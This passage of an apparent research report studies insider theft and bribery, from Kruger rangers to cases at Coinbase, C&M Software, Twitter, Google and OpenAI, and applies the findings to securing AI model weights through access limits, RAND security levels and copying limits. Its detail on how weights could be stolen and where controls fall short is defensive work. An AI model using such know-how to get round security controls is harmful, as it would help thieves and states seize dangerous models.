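Close surveillance might also make honest people less loyal. The risk of detection seemed to reduce honesty in Schulze and Frank's plumber experiment. Several restaurant managers whom Pierce and colleagues interviewed worried that accusing waiters could cause resentment and lower productivity, so most told the staff about the program informally or announced it in advance.

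The monitoring doesn't seem to have hurt the restaurants. Average tips rose slightly, which suggests that service improved. Waiters with no recorded thefts became less likely to leave, though this result depends on the choice of statistical model. The data show no sign of widespread anger among waiters. Honest waiters may have benefited, because managers gave more hours to those with no recorded thefts.

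Resentment can also show up in ways other than theft. In the field experiment in *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, researchers hired students to identify euro coins and checked some students' work. Monitoring improved the work only when mistakes carried harsh penalties, but it made people less punctual whatever the penalty. It had no effect on theft, and 10% of participants stole overall. An employer who looks only at the monitored task could therefore miss problems elsewhere, such as a park ranger who turns up late or does only what the roster demands.

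Nagin and colleagues found that call-centre workers' reactions to monitoring varied with how well they thought the company treated them. The same polygraph test might therefore cause little trouble in one workplace and a great deal in another.

Kruger looks like a difficult place to introduce it. In News24's *To stop rhino poaching, deal with rangers in the pay of syndicates*, Emile Smidt, who has studied rangers' working conditions there, describes a complete breakdown of trust among the staff. Flanagan reports that the park's crackdown on insiders led black rangers to accuse white managers of racial discrimination, assault and torture.

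SANParks presents the tests as a chance for honest rangers to show that they are trustworthy, but this is less persuasive because honest people sometimes fail. SANParks also plans to test senior managers on new contracts, which may do more to win acceptance. It makes sense for security too, since Landela had more to sell than any field ranger.

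## Case reports of staff who sold or took digital assets

Most evidence about insiders who sell or take digital assets comes from company filings, police statements, lawsuits and a few trials. These sources vary in reliability. A civil complaint, for example, gives only the plaintiff's version, so it deserves less trust than a conviction by a jury that heard both sides.

### Coinbase's support agents

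On 11 May 2025, a stranger emailed Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, claiming to have data about its customers and demanding money to keep it private. Coinbase (2025) told US regulators four days later that the sender had apparently paid several support workers outside the United States to collect the data. These workers could see customers' names, addresses, identity documents and account balances, but could not move their money. Criminals used such details to pose as Coinbase staff and persuade customers to hand over their cryptocurrency.

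Some of the workers were in Indore, India, at a service centre run by the American outsourcing firm TaskUs. Weiss and Roberts (2025), in *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach*, report that TaskUs workers in India earned $500–700 a month, according to someone familiar with their wages. White, who writes a newsletter, gives a lower figure, under $5,000 a year. A crypto investigator told Weiss and Roberts that such wages give agents an economic reason to take bribes. The pay was tiny compared with what the data was worth to a thief, but it was more than India's GDP per person, so these may have been fairly good jobs by local standards. An agent could have earned more than other local jobs paid and still have been bribed for a small sum.

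The bribes are known mainly from a lawsuit that customers' lawyers brought against TaskUs. According to Weiss (2025), in *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers*, the lawyers allege that the hackers paid $200 for each photo of a customer's account, about ten days' pay for someone who earns $600 a month. They also allege that one employee sometimes took 200 photos in a day, which would have earned her $40,000, or more than five years' pay.

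According to Cryptonewz's *Coinbase Data Hack Suspect Named*, the plaintiffs estimate that the bribes totaled at least $500,000. At $200 a photo, that would pay for only 2,500 photos, but the plaintiffs say one employee's phone held data on more than 10,000 customers. Either the hackers did not pay for every customer's data or the bribes totaled much more than $500,000.

Coinbase first estimated that the theft would cost it $180–400 million, and by the end of July it had booked $307 million in expenses, according to Fortune (2025). On these figures, each dollar of bribes cost Coinbase about $600. The thieves made less than Coinbase lost, because its estimate covered security repairs as well as customer refunds. If they made a third of what Coinbase lost, they took in about $200 for each dollar they paid the agents.

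In the months before the blackmailer's email, Coinbase's monitoring had detected individual workers looking at data without a business reason. The company fired them and warned the affected customers, but it realised they were part of one campaign only when the email arrived. Coinbase says the theft began in December 2024, while the plaintiffs say it began in September. TaskUs laid off 226 people in Indore in January 2025, so the scheme there ran for between a few weeks and four months.

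TaskUs says that only two of its employees stole data and that the lawsuit has no merit. If that is right and both were among the 226 people it laid off, the other 224 had stolen nothing. The plaintiffs, relying on a former employee, allege that team leaders and managers who were supposed to supervise the agents took part, and that TaskUs dismissed so many people because it could not tell who was involved. In December 2025, Coinbase's chief executive announced the arrest of a former agent in India, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

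### A password at C&M Software

C&M Software connects Brazilian financial firms to Pix, the central bank's instant payment system. Police say that João Roque, who had worked in C&M's IT department since 2022, sold his login to thieves. LACNIC (2025), the internet registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, published a security firm's account of the case, based on police statements and press reports. According to this account, somebody approached Roque at a bar in São Paulo in March 2025. He received R$5,000 in cash for his login and password, and another R$10,000 for entering commands that gave the thieves remote access. The two payments came to about US$2,700, according to The Record's *Brazilian police arrest IT worker over $100 million cyber theft*.

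In the early hours of Monday 30 June, the thieves took R$541 million (about $100 million) from the reserve account of one C&M client, the financial company BMP, in 166 transfers over five hours. Two other institutions told police they had lost R$104 million and R$49 million. BMP found out at 4 a.m., when an employee of another bank called about an incoming transfer of R$18 million, and BMP then alerted C&M. By then the thieves had had Roque's password for about three months.

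Police arrested Roque on 3 July. According to the Associated Press' *Police in Brazil arrest suspect over $100M banking hack* (2025), police say he confessed to selling his credentials, which is not a court's finding. The Associated Press could not immediately reach his lawyers. C&M blames "social engineering", meaning that criminals manipulated an employee, and denies any flaw in its systems. These accounts do not give Roque's salary, but for a junior developer earning, say, R$5,000 a month, the bribe would have been worth three months' pay.

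| | Coinbase | C&M Software |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders' pay | about $500–700 a month | unknown |
| Bribes | at least $500,000 (plaintiffs' estimate) | R$15,000 (police account) |
| Loss | $307 million | R$541 million at BMP alone |
| Bribes as a share of the loss | 0.16% | 0.003% |
| Loss per dollar or real of bribes | about 600 | about 36,000 |

BMP says that it recovered R$160 million, which brings the last figure for C&M down to about 25,000.

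### Why the bribes were so small

A Kruger ranger's first payment for information was about a tenth of what prosecutors thought one rhino horn was worth. The shares in these two cases are far smaller. One likely reason is that a digital thief has many possible accomplices and needs very few. Someone familiar with the Coinbase theft told Weiss and Roberts that the hackers had also targeted other outsourcing firms, sometimes successfully. With thousands of agents to choose from, the hackers did not need to pay more than the cheapest one would accept.

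Unlike a ranger bribed by a rhino poacher, an insider who sells digital access may also have no idea what it is worth. Roque was first paid for a password, and he may not have known that the group planned to empty bank reserves.

Roque's case also casts doubt on the usual assumption in economic models that the insider knows the chance of being caught. Police arrested him three days after the theft. If he had expected that, R$15,000 would have been far too little to justify losing his job and possibly his freedom. Presumably he either didn't think about the risk or thought that nobody would trace the theft to him.

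No realistic salary could have made this theft unprofitable. If the thieves expected to keep only a tenth of BMP's money, they could have afforded a bribe of up to R$54 million. With a 10% chance of detection, Roque would have refused that much only if he stood to lose more than R$540 million by being caught. Higher pay might have helped if the thieves had a small budget for bribes or could not convince him that they would pay more after the theft.

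Limiting what a thief can do with an insider's help looks more promising. When Brazil's central bank let C&M resume Pix transfers, it allowed them only on weekdays between 6:30 and 18:30, when more people would be watching. Coinbase began requiring extra identity checks for large withdrawals from flagged accounts. Like dehorning, both measures reduce what a thief can expect to gain from a bribe.

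### Saudi Arabia and a Twitter manager

Ahmad Abouammo ran Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East, a much better job than customer support in Indore. In 2022, a jury convicted him of spying for Saudi Arabia, and a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison. Prosecutors said he passed on private information about critics of the kingdom for hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Mint.

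The buyer in this case was a government that wanted to identify its critics, not resell what it bought. Resale value does not limit what such a buyer can offer, so its maximum offer depends on its budget and on how much it cares about identifying them. Menn reports in *Judge dismisses suit accusing X of conspiring with Saudi Arabia* that the spy network identified the author of one set of anonymous tweets, whom Saudi Arabia then arrested, tortured and sentenced to 20 years.

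Twitter seems to have needed outside help to find the spies. The FBI warned it about a problem with Saudi spying in 2015, and within two days Twitter had identified a man named Alzabarah as a spy and handed his laptop to investigators. He and another man whom prosecutors charged fled the country. An insider who can safely flee abroad has less to fear from detection, because a court may never punish him.

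### Linwei Ding's plans for a company

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. On 21 May 2022 he began copying confidential files to a personal account, and he continued for almost a year. The files described the chips, networking equipment and software that Google uses to train large AI models, but the trade secrets in the case did not include model weights. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* gives the total as more than 2,000 pages. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) cites an earlier Reuters report of about 14,000 pages, of which 105 contained trade secrets.

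Nobody appears to have bribed him. By June 2022 he was in talks to become chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and in 2023 he founded his own. He told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. A document he circulated that November said his company only had to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

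In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government. In August, the judge overturned the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that China's government would benefit. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The trade-secret convictions stand, but Ding was appealing by October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

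On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* notes that this was above the standard range of zero to six months. He must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. Two Kruger rangers who killed a rhino while on patrol got 14 years each. The laws are too different for a close comparison, but punishment for stealing very valuable files can evidently be mild. If would-be thieves expect a sentence like Ding's, their main risk is losing their career.

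Ding still had his job and his access in December 2023, about 19 months after the first upload, when he downloaded the files to his own computer. He resigned less than two weeks later. According to *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (McConnell, 2026), prosecutors indicated at trial that Google had detected unusual activity and reported it. McConnell notes that Ding used ordinary permissions and approved tools, which makes such copying hard to distinguish from normal work. Ding's lawyers argued that a large number of employees and contractors could see many of the documents. The jury rejected this defence, but if the claim is true, a thief could have approached any of those people.

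### xAI's claims against Xuechen Li

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in 2025. It accuses him of downloading confidential material about its Grok chatbot and taking it with him to a competitor, according to SC Media's *What the recent xAI case taught us about insider risk*. Mint identifies the competitor as OpenAI. These are the claims of one party in a civil suit, and neither account says that Li took model weights.

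xAI alleges that Li's motive was a job with a rival. SC Media's commentary also mentions reports that Li deleted logs to hide his actions. If so, records that employees can't alter would be at least as useful at an AI company as they were in Kruger, where a vehicle's tracking data helped to convict Rodney Landela. Neither account says how long the copying went on before xAI noticed.

### The recorder at OpenAI

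Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, is the best-paid insider whose earnings are public. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that he earned $385,000 a year and received $2.2 million in shares when he joined in July 2025. Prosecutors allege that on 28 September 2026 he hid an audio recorder in a conference room where executives discussed research and strategy. OpenAI staff found the recorder about two days later, and police arrested him on 9 October.

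Alfozan is charged with using a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison, according to Yeni Şafak's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over 'covert recording device'*. Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent, a point his lawyer has emphasised. The Chinese news outlet Ifeng reported in November 2026 that he had pleaded not guilty and that his lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character". OpenAI says it found no sign that anyone had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

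Prosecutors have not publicly described a bribe. They say that a member of the Saudi royal family exchanged messages with Alfozan throughout 2025 and 2026 and urged him to join a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia. Alfozan agreed that the kingdom needed him more than the United States did, but said he would not leave until his stock vested, according to Hindustan Times' *Arrested OpenAI engineer was in touch with a member of Saudi royal*. He had a one-way ticket to Riyadh, dated three days after his arrest. It is still unproved that he planted the recorder, or that he did so for the Saudis.

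The recorder was in place for only a few days, but other activity may have gone unnoticed for longer. Prosecutors say his phone contained photographs of at least one other hidden recorder and of equipment in other meeting rooms. He joined OpenAI in mid-2025, so his contact with the royal could have begun before he had access to anything, but prosecutors have not accused him of taking the job to spy.

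Unvested shares work like a forfeitable pension. An engineer with $1.5 million of unvested shares and a 10% chance of being caught faces an extra expected loss of $150,000 from taking a bribe. This is a large sum for a criminal gang that wants a photo of somebody's account, but a government could easily pay it. The deterrent also disappears on the day the shares vest, which may be when the engineer is about to leave for another employer.

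### When the reward is another job

Ding's case and the allegations against Li don't fit the usual model of bribery well. Neither needed a bribe as a motive to take files, because knowledge from the old employer could be useful in the next job. McConnell compares Ding with Xiaorong You, a scientist whom a jury convicted of stealing coating formulas worth about $120 million for a planned venture in China. Of the four better-paid insiders, only Abouammo was convicted of spying for an outsider who paid him.

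A job offer can also make an existing salary a weaker deterrent. Suppose an engineer earns $400,000 and could get $250,000 elsewhere after being dismissed for theft. The job premium is then $150,000 a year. If a foreign company would pay $350,000 despite the dismissal, the premium falls to $50,000. The employer would have to raise the engineer's pay by $100,000 to restore it, and the foreign company could then raise its own offer.

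The theft may even make the offer worth more. Ding used Google's technology to attract investors to his company. In his case, undisclosed work for another company would have been a better warning sign than debts or unexplained deposits. An employer who thinks only about bribes would watch for those, but someone like Ding might have neither.

### Stolen model weights

According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by experts from many countries, there were no known confirmed thefts of a leading company's model weights as of December 2025. No public report seems to have confirmed one between then and early December 2026, although outsiders have broken into AI companies' systems.

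In July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI got into some of OpenAI's internal systems, including its main code repository. OpenAI says the repository does not contain model weights, according to a Reuters investigation carried by NDTV. In October, the startup Cathedral said it had broken into Anthropic's systems and reached internal discussions of sensitive model details. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic account records, but no weights were exposed, according to the company's account in an eSecurity Planet report that month. In 2023, an intruder took details of OpenAI's GPT-4 model, but OpenAI said this person had reached only company-wide chat channels.

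Model weights have also leaked after companies shared them with outsiders. In 2023, somebody posted Meta's LLaMA model online while Meta was sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, the head of Mistral, a French AI company, said that an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer had leaked one of its older models. Because outsiders already had access to both models, these leaks are weak evidence of how hard it is to steal weights that a company keeps to itself. But the second shows that an insider may give weights away without being bribed.

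The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. If each theft had a 30% chance of becoming public, two thefts would both stay hidden 49% of the time, and five would all stay hidden 17% of the time. With a 10% chance, all five would stay hidden 59% of the time. Nobody knows the real chance, and when a company says it found no sign of theft, that covers only the records it kept and checked.

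### Reasoning from insiders who got caught

Like Landela's case, these cases show that good pay does not keep every insider honest. Abouammo had a responsible job, and Ding was an engineer at one of the world's richest companies. The cases cannot show how many of their colleagues would have sold or taken something if they had earned less. They also cannot show that low-paid staff are more corrupt, because companies usually employ many more low-paid staff than well-paid ones.

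Suppose a company has 10,000 support agents and 500 engineers, and investigators catch ten agents and one engineer. They have then caught 0.1% of the agents and 0.2% of the engineers. If they catch half of the corrupt agents but only a quarter of the corrupt engineers, who know the systems better, the true rates are 0.2% and 0.8%. Anyone who looked only at the list of culprits would see mostly agents, who are paid less, and would blame low pay.

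We are also more likely to hear about thefts that are easy to discover. Money disappeared from BMP's account in a single night. Coinbase's customers lost money in scams for months, and in February 2025 the online investigator zachxbt complained publicly that the losses ran to tens of millions of dollars a month, as White recounts. Someone who steals an AI model and runs it privately may leave no victims to complain. Cases like Ding's, where the insider seeks investors based on what he knows, are probably easier to discover than cases where a government uses the material in secret.

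The ratios of bribes to losses have a similar bias. C&M became news because the loss was enormous. The table would omit an employee who sold a password to thieves who then failed to steal anything, or one who turned down R$15,000. The ratios show that a thief sometimes has to pay very little relative to the loss, but they can't be used to estimate what a typical employee would accept.

Estimates of the number of undetected insiders are not much better. "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there," Randy Watt, whose firm assesses companies' security, said in a Mint story. He may be right, but he gave no basis for the number, and his firm benefits if companies believe him. Companies could collect better evidence by counting the approaches from outsiders that their staff report. OpenAI already warns employees that outsiders may offer them money or befriend them to get information.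 If it also arranged realistic test approaches, it could use the share that staff reported to estimate roughly how many real ones go unreported.

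## What the findings imply for people with access to AI model weights

No public report describes anyone bribing an employee for a leading AI company's model weights. Predictions about how AI staff would respond to a bribe therefore have to rely on evidence about rangers, officials, waiters and students, who differ from AI staff in their pay, what they guard and who might want it.

### Who can reach the weights

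Researchers and engineers train the models, test them and write the software that runs them, but few need to be able to copy the weights. RAND (2024) notes that most uses of a model don't require the ability to read the full weights. A researcher can ask the model questions, or train it further, through software that doesn't give them access to the weights. A company could therefore have thousands of staff who use its best model and only a few dozen who could steal it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies tell regulators roughly how many employees and contractors have each kind of access.

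Security staff may be able to grant access or silence an alert, and executives may be able to overrule everyone else. RAND's list of threats includes company leaders who secretly sell access. RAND recommends telling staff how to report a senior official to an outside body such as the FBI.

Data centre technicians, who may work for a cloud provider, can touch the machines that hold the weights. Guards and cleaners can get close to machines and screens without an account on the system. RAND recounts that attackers posing as overnight cleaners installed keystroke recorders at the London office of the Japanese bank Sumitomo Mitsui in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. Mint reports that OpenAI tells employees to wipe their whiteboards in case kitchen or cleaning staff are compromised.

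Pay varies widely among people with access to model weights. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of planting a recorder at OpenAI, earned $385,000 a year and received $2.2 million in shares when he joined. The outsourced support agents who sold Coinbase's customer data earned $500–700 a month, so his salary was at least 45 times theirs. Such agents wouldn't normally have access to model weights, but their pay shows how little a technology company's contractors can earn.

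### What stolen weights are worth

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) call model weights "potentially worth billions" in *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda based on the views of more than 20 specialists. They may be worth that much to the company that owns them, but a thief could probably sell them for much less. In a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee guesses that another country might pay more than $100 million, then gives reasons to doubt even that.

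One reason is that a thief who wanted to sell public access to a stolen model would need large numbers of specialised chips, and would have to compete with the original company, which already has them. Banerjee thinks that even a country such as Russia couldn't match OpenAI's prices. A buyer with the chips and expertise could train an equivalent model instead, so it would have little reason to pay more than the training cost unless it was in a hurry. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023.

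Weights also lose value quickly. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, developers could match a $200 million model for about $71 million after one year and $25 million after two, even if chips got no cheaper.

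Free alternatives further reduce the value of stolen weights. American companies are increasingly using Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, because they are cheap and good enough, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. A thief could charge these companies only for what the stolen model does better. Rivals can also imitate a model without an insider's help by training their own on its answers, a method called distillation.

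The main exception is an unreleased model. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026, according to Delaney and colleagues. Banerjee thinks an unreleased model would be most valuable if it greatly sped up AI research, since a country that was behind could use it to catch up. If so, staff are likely to get the largest bribe offers in the weeks before a release.

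Some buyers don't care about resale and may want a model for hacking, surveillance or weapons research, with its safety training removed. In the 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey, the head of the non-profit Palisade Research, said his group had stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. The market price is a poor guide to what such a buyer would pay, as with Saudi Arabia's spying on its critics at Twitter.

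### An engineer and a technician

Employees forfeit unvested shares if they leave or lose their job before a set date. The shares therefore work like the bond that Becker and Stigler wanted recruits to pay for, except that an AI company in effect pays for its engineers' bonds.

The table calculates the reservation bribe for two hypothetical insiders by multiplying the chance of being caught by what the insider would lose. The calculation counts five years of extra pay and leaves out any moral objection to theft.

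| | Engineer | Data-centre technician |
|---|---|---|
| Unvested shares | $3,000,000 | none |
| Extra pay compared with the next-best job | $750,000 | $50,000 |
| Prison, fines and a damaged career | $1,250,000 | $100,000 |
| Total loss if caught | $5,000,000 | $150,000 |
| Reservation bribe with a 10% chance of being caught | $500,000 | $15,000 |

Next, consider what three buyers could offer. Only the $100 million has a source, and that source is Banerjee's guess.

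| | Value of the weights to the buyer | Chance of success | Other costs, including the risk of punishment | Maximum offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal gang | $2 million | 30% | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Rival company | $50 million | 30% | $11 million | $4 million |
| State | $100 million | 50% | $10 million | $40 million |

The gang can afford to bribe the technician but not the engineer, so the shares protect the weights from some thieves, but not from a state. RAND cites estimates that North Korea spends $400–800 million on hacking and similar operations, and the engineer's reservation bribe is about 0.1% of that. With a 10% chance of detection, the engineer would need to have $400 million to lose to be deterred from taking a $40 million offer. Even certain detection wouldn't be enough if the engineer could keep the money, because $40 million is eight times the engineer's total loss.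 If the authorities could confiscate the bribe, a detection probability of about 89% would be enough to deter the engineer. But a state can pay into a foreign account and offer the engineer a home, and two men accused of spying for Saudi Arabia at Twitter fled the country.

This fits the studies of real pay changes. Higher pay may well stop an engineer from selling a password to a gang, but none of those studies tested the kind of bribe a state could offer.

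A rival company could offer the engineer a job instead of a bribe. Unvested shares give the engineer some reason to stay, since leaving means losing them, but the rival can replace them with shares of its own.

The bond also shrinks as shares vest. If three-quarters of the engineer's shares vest and the company grants no more, the reservation bribe falls from $500,000 to $275,000. Unlike a salary, vested shares can still deter theft, because news of the theft may lower their value even if nobody finds the thief. An engineer with $10 million in vested shares would lose $500,000 if the price fell by 5%. An engineer who can sell the shares before the price falls avoids this loss, and Mint reported in October 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were both expected to list on the stock market.

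Raising the technician's pay looks impractical, because deterring the gang's $300,000 offer through pay alone would take an extra $570,000 a year for five years. Making sure the technician has little to sell would be much cheaper. RAND recommends encrypting stored weights even at its lowest security level, so that the contents of a drive are useless without a key. Physical access can still help a sophisticated attacker, but the attacker would probably also need a second insider.

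The formula treats a dollar as equally valuable to both people. An engineer who is already rich may care less about another million, which would raise the reservation bribe. Feelings of unfairness could lower it. In the factories Greenberg studied, workers stole more when managers explained a pay cut poorly. An engineer who joined a year too late to get rich could feel just as badly treated as those workers, despite earning far more.

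### When one theft is enough

Catching an engineer who has already stolen model weights doesn't undo the theft, whereas a park that catches a corrupt ranger after one rhino has died can still save the others. Monitoring therefore has to deter the theft or stop it in progress, and it has to work every time. If a company has a 90% chance of stopping each attempt, it has only a 35% chance of stopping all of ten independent attempts.

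In Olken's study, guaranteed audits reduced missing road money by about 30%, a worthwhile gain. A company that cut its risk of losing its model weights by 30% would still face most of that risk, so it needs a larger reduction.

Computers can record every time somebody opens a file, whereas a ranger may be alone in the bush for hours. The records help only if somebody checks them quickly, and Ding copied files for almost a year. Colleagues may also notice things that software doesn't detect. RAND cites a US Department of Defense study of employees convicted of taking information. In almost 40% of the cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. The study leaves out people who were never caught, but the figure suggests that it is worthwhile to make concerns easy to report.

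### Insiders who don't know whom they are helping

Economic models of bribery usually assume that the insider knows what the thief wants. RAND points out that a spy can hide their identity and purpose. The spy might offer to pay an employee to try a new product, or approach a scientist at a conference with an attractive business proposal. An employee who suspects nothing has no reason to weigh the bribe against the risk.

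The spy can also choose a story that fits the employee's beliefs. RAND's examples are an employee who thinks the company should be more transparent and one who thinks AI is advancing too fast. In the formula, the moral cost of helping then becomes a moral benefit. If our engineer valued the supposed good cause at $600,000, that would outweigh the expected loss of $500,000, and the engineer would help without being paid. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade, was recruited through her opposition to American policy in Central America, so more pay might not have stopped her.

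High pay can make threats more effective. RAND describes spies who persuade someone to take a small improper step, such as copying one file, and then threaten to report it. Syndicates trap rangers in Kruger in a similar way, but an engineer with $5 million to lose has far more to fear from exposure. A company could reduce the pressure by being lenient with employees who report an early mistake. A state may also threaten relatives who live under its control, and no salary can offset that threat.

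Companies have started to prepare staff for such approaches. In one OpenAI training scenario, a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a playground and asks about work. Other sessions cover spies who offer money, romance or sex, and staff at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings, according to Mint. The studies of pay did not examine training like this, and nobody seems to have measured whether it works.

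Planted accomplices are another problem that pay can't solve. Gekker and colleagues note that North Korean operatives have used stolen identities and AI-generated images to get remote IT jobs in the United States. RAND adds that an intelligence agency can train suitable candidates long before it chooses a target, because many employers look for the same qualifications.

### RAND's security levels

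Most later work on protecting weights builds on the five security levels that RAND published in 2024. For each level, RAND names a type of attacker and lists the measures a company would probably need to stop it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures that affect insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Limited access to the weights and a log of who used it |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Security training (insider threats are outside this level's scope) |
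| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disgruntled employees | An insider-threat programme, background checks and approval by two people |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Integrity tests and closer monitoring of people with direct access |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | No one works with the weights alone; bodyguards for key staff |

At SL3, the company checks the background of every employee and screens those with access to weights or other sensitive systems every six months. It lets at most 100 people run their own programs on the weights under strict output limits. Up to 50 can work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 can make copies.

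Small groups with access to model weights are safer, as small teams of guards are, because they are less likely to include someone who would accept a thief's offer. If 1% of staff would accept, the chance that at least one person would do so is 63% in a group of 100, 39% in a group of 50 and 18% in a group of 20. In a group of 1,000 it is almost certain. The 1% is invented, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure or on whether the motive is money, so this is one of the findings that applies best to model weights.

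The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to a company's model weights. Some insisted that a company can't secure its weights without drastically reducing that number, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile. RAND suggests that safer software could help by letting researchers do most of their work without access to the raw weights. Relying on a very small group also carries a risk, because the company may come to depend on one person whom it can't easily replace or suspend.

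Restricting access also makes screening more practical. In the earlier example, testing 2,000 staff produced about 200 false alarms, whereas testing 20 would produce about two. RAND says it is unclear how well integrity tests predict misconduct, although some kinds have deterred it. The evidence on polygraphs is similar.

Multi-party authorisation should also protect weights better than it protects rhinos. Two rangers on patrol can agree to shoot a rhino, but software can block the copying of a file until a second person approves. At SL3, at least two people must approve changes to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy of the weights. The rule is weaker if approval becomes routine or if a corrupt manager can choose who approves. At SL4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours before some changes take effect, which gives other staff time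 to object.

SL5 includes bodyguards partly to make threats and extortion less likely. Pulejo and Querubín found more attacks on Italian politicians whose pay had risen, so a company that makes its staff hard to bribe may also need to think about their safety.

RAND based the levels on expert judgement, not on trials, and the experts disagreed most about the highest ones. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Gekker and colleagues estimate that an AI company could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years, but SL5 would take at least five years and need government help. Jeffrey, who had worked on Anthropic's security, guessed in early 2024 that most leading companies were between SL2 and SL3 and that SL5 would cost about a third of a company's budget.

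### Limits on copying compared with dehorning

Dehorning rhinos worked by leaving poachers less to gain from a corrupt ranger. Limits on copying model weights could likewise leave thieves less to gain from a corrupt employee at an AI company. In one of RAND's examples, a researcher can run any program on the machine that holds the weights but can take out only one gigabyte of results a month. Copying a one-terabyte model would take one researcher about 83 years. Fifty researchers working together could do it in 20 months. By then, the cost of matching the model would have fallen by more than 80% at the rate Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report. RAND recommends a large safety margin because a compressed or incomplete copy could still be useful.

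Limits on copying could greatly reduce bribes. The state in our example could pay up to $40 million because it had a 50% chance of getting weights worth $100 million and would spend $10 million on other costs. If limits on copying cut the chance to 5%, the expected gain would be only $5 million, so the state would expect to lose money even if the engineer helped for free.

RAND suggests going further with a tamper-resistant hardware device that runs the model but can't output its weights, so that even a group of corrupt insiders couldn't copy them. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked its development eighth among their most important priorities, so it is more a future aim than something companies can rely on now.

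Dehorning leaves a poacher only a stump to take, but a copying limit doesn't reduce the value of the weights to a thief who gets around it. The closest counterpart to dehorning would be to publish the weights, since nobody would pay a bribe for a file that is free to download. However, this would also give the weights to everyone who wanted to steal them.

Thieves may also switch to another target, as some poachers seem to have done when reserves in KwaZulu-Natal dehorned their rhinos. People trying to steal weights might turn to a less careful company or look for knowledge instead. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that valuable research methods can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, which a limit on data leaving a server doesn't prevent. Whoever hid a recorder in OpenAI's conference room presumably wanted information from conversations there.

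RAND's experts also disagreed about whether output limits are worth having. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and seriously hamper legitimate work. Nobody has run a study of output limits like the rhino study, in which several reserves adopted a measure at different times and researchers could see what happened.

### What companies promise

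Laws in California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plans. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific and commits the companies that sign it to protecting against insider threats.

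Companies' security commitments can exclude the hardest cases. OpenAI's safety framework requires safeguards to withstand malicious people inside the company as well as outside. In its February 2026 risk report, which Delaney and colleagues quote, Anthropic says that "sophisticated insiders" are beyond the scope of its ASL-3 safeguards because stopping them would take more investment in security than it had yet made. Delaney and colleagues give people working with a state's intelligence service as an example. Anthropic was at least open about this gap, but the insiders it excludes are the ones a salary is least likely to deter.

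In a Reuters investigation that NDTV carried in November 2026, five people familiar with the matter said OpenAI staff had warned top leaders and the board for years that foreign governments could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. Some of the warnings came before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Anyone with access to the company's main code repository could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it for them. Some staff concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

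OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions show these protections are working. It said it stores much of its most sensitive work separately under strict access controls, has restricted access to sensitive research and now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. One of Reuters' sources said a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August.

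The sources were anonymous and some may have had grievances, but five people giving similar accounts are harder to dismiss than one. Most of the complaints were about code and research documents, and they don't show that an ordinary employee could have copied the weights.

### Vetting and its costs

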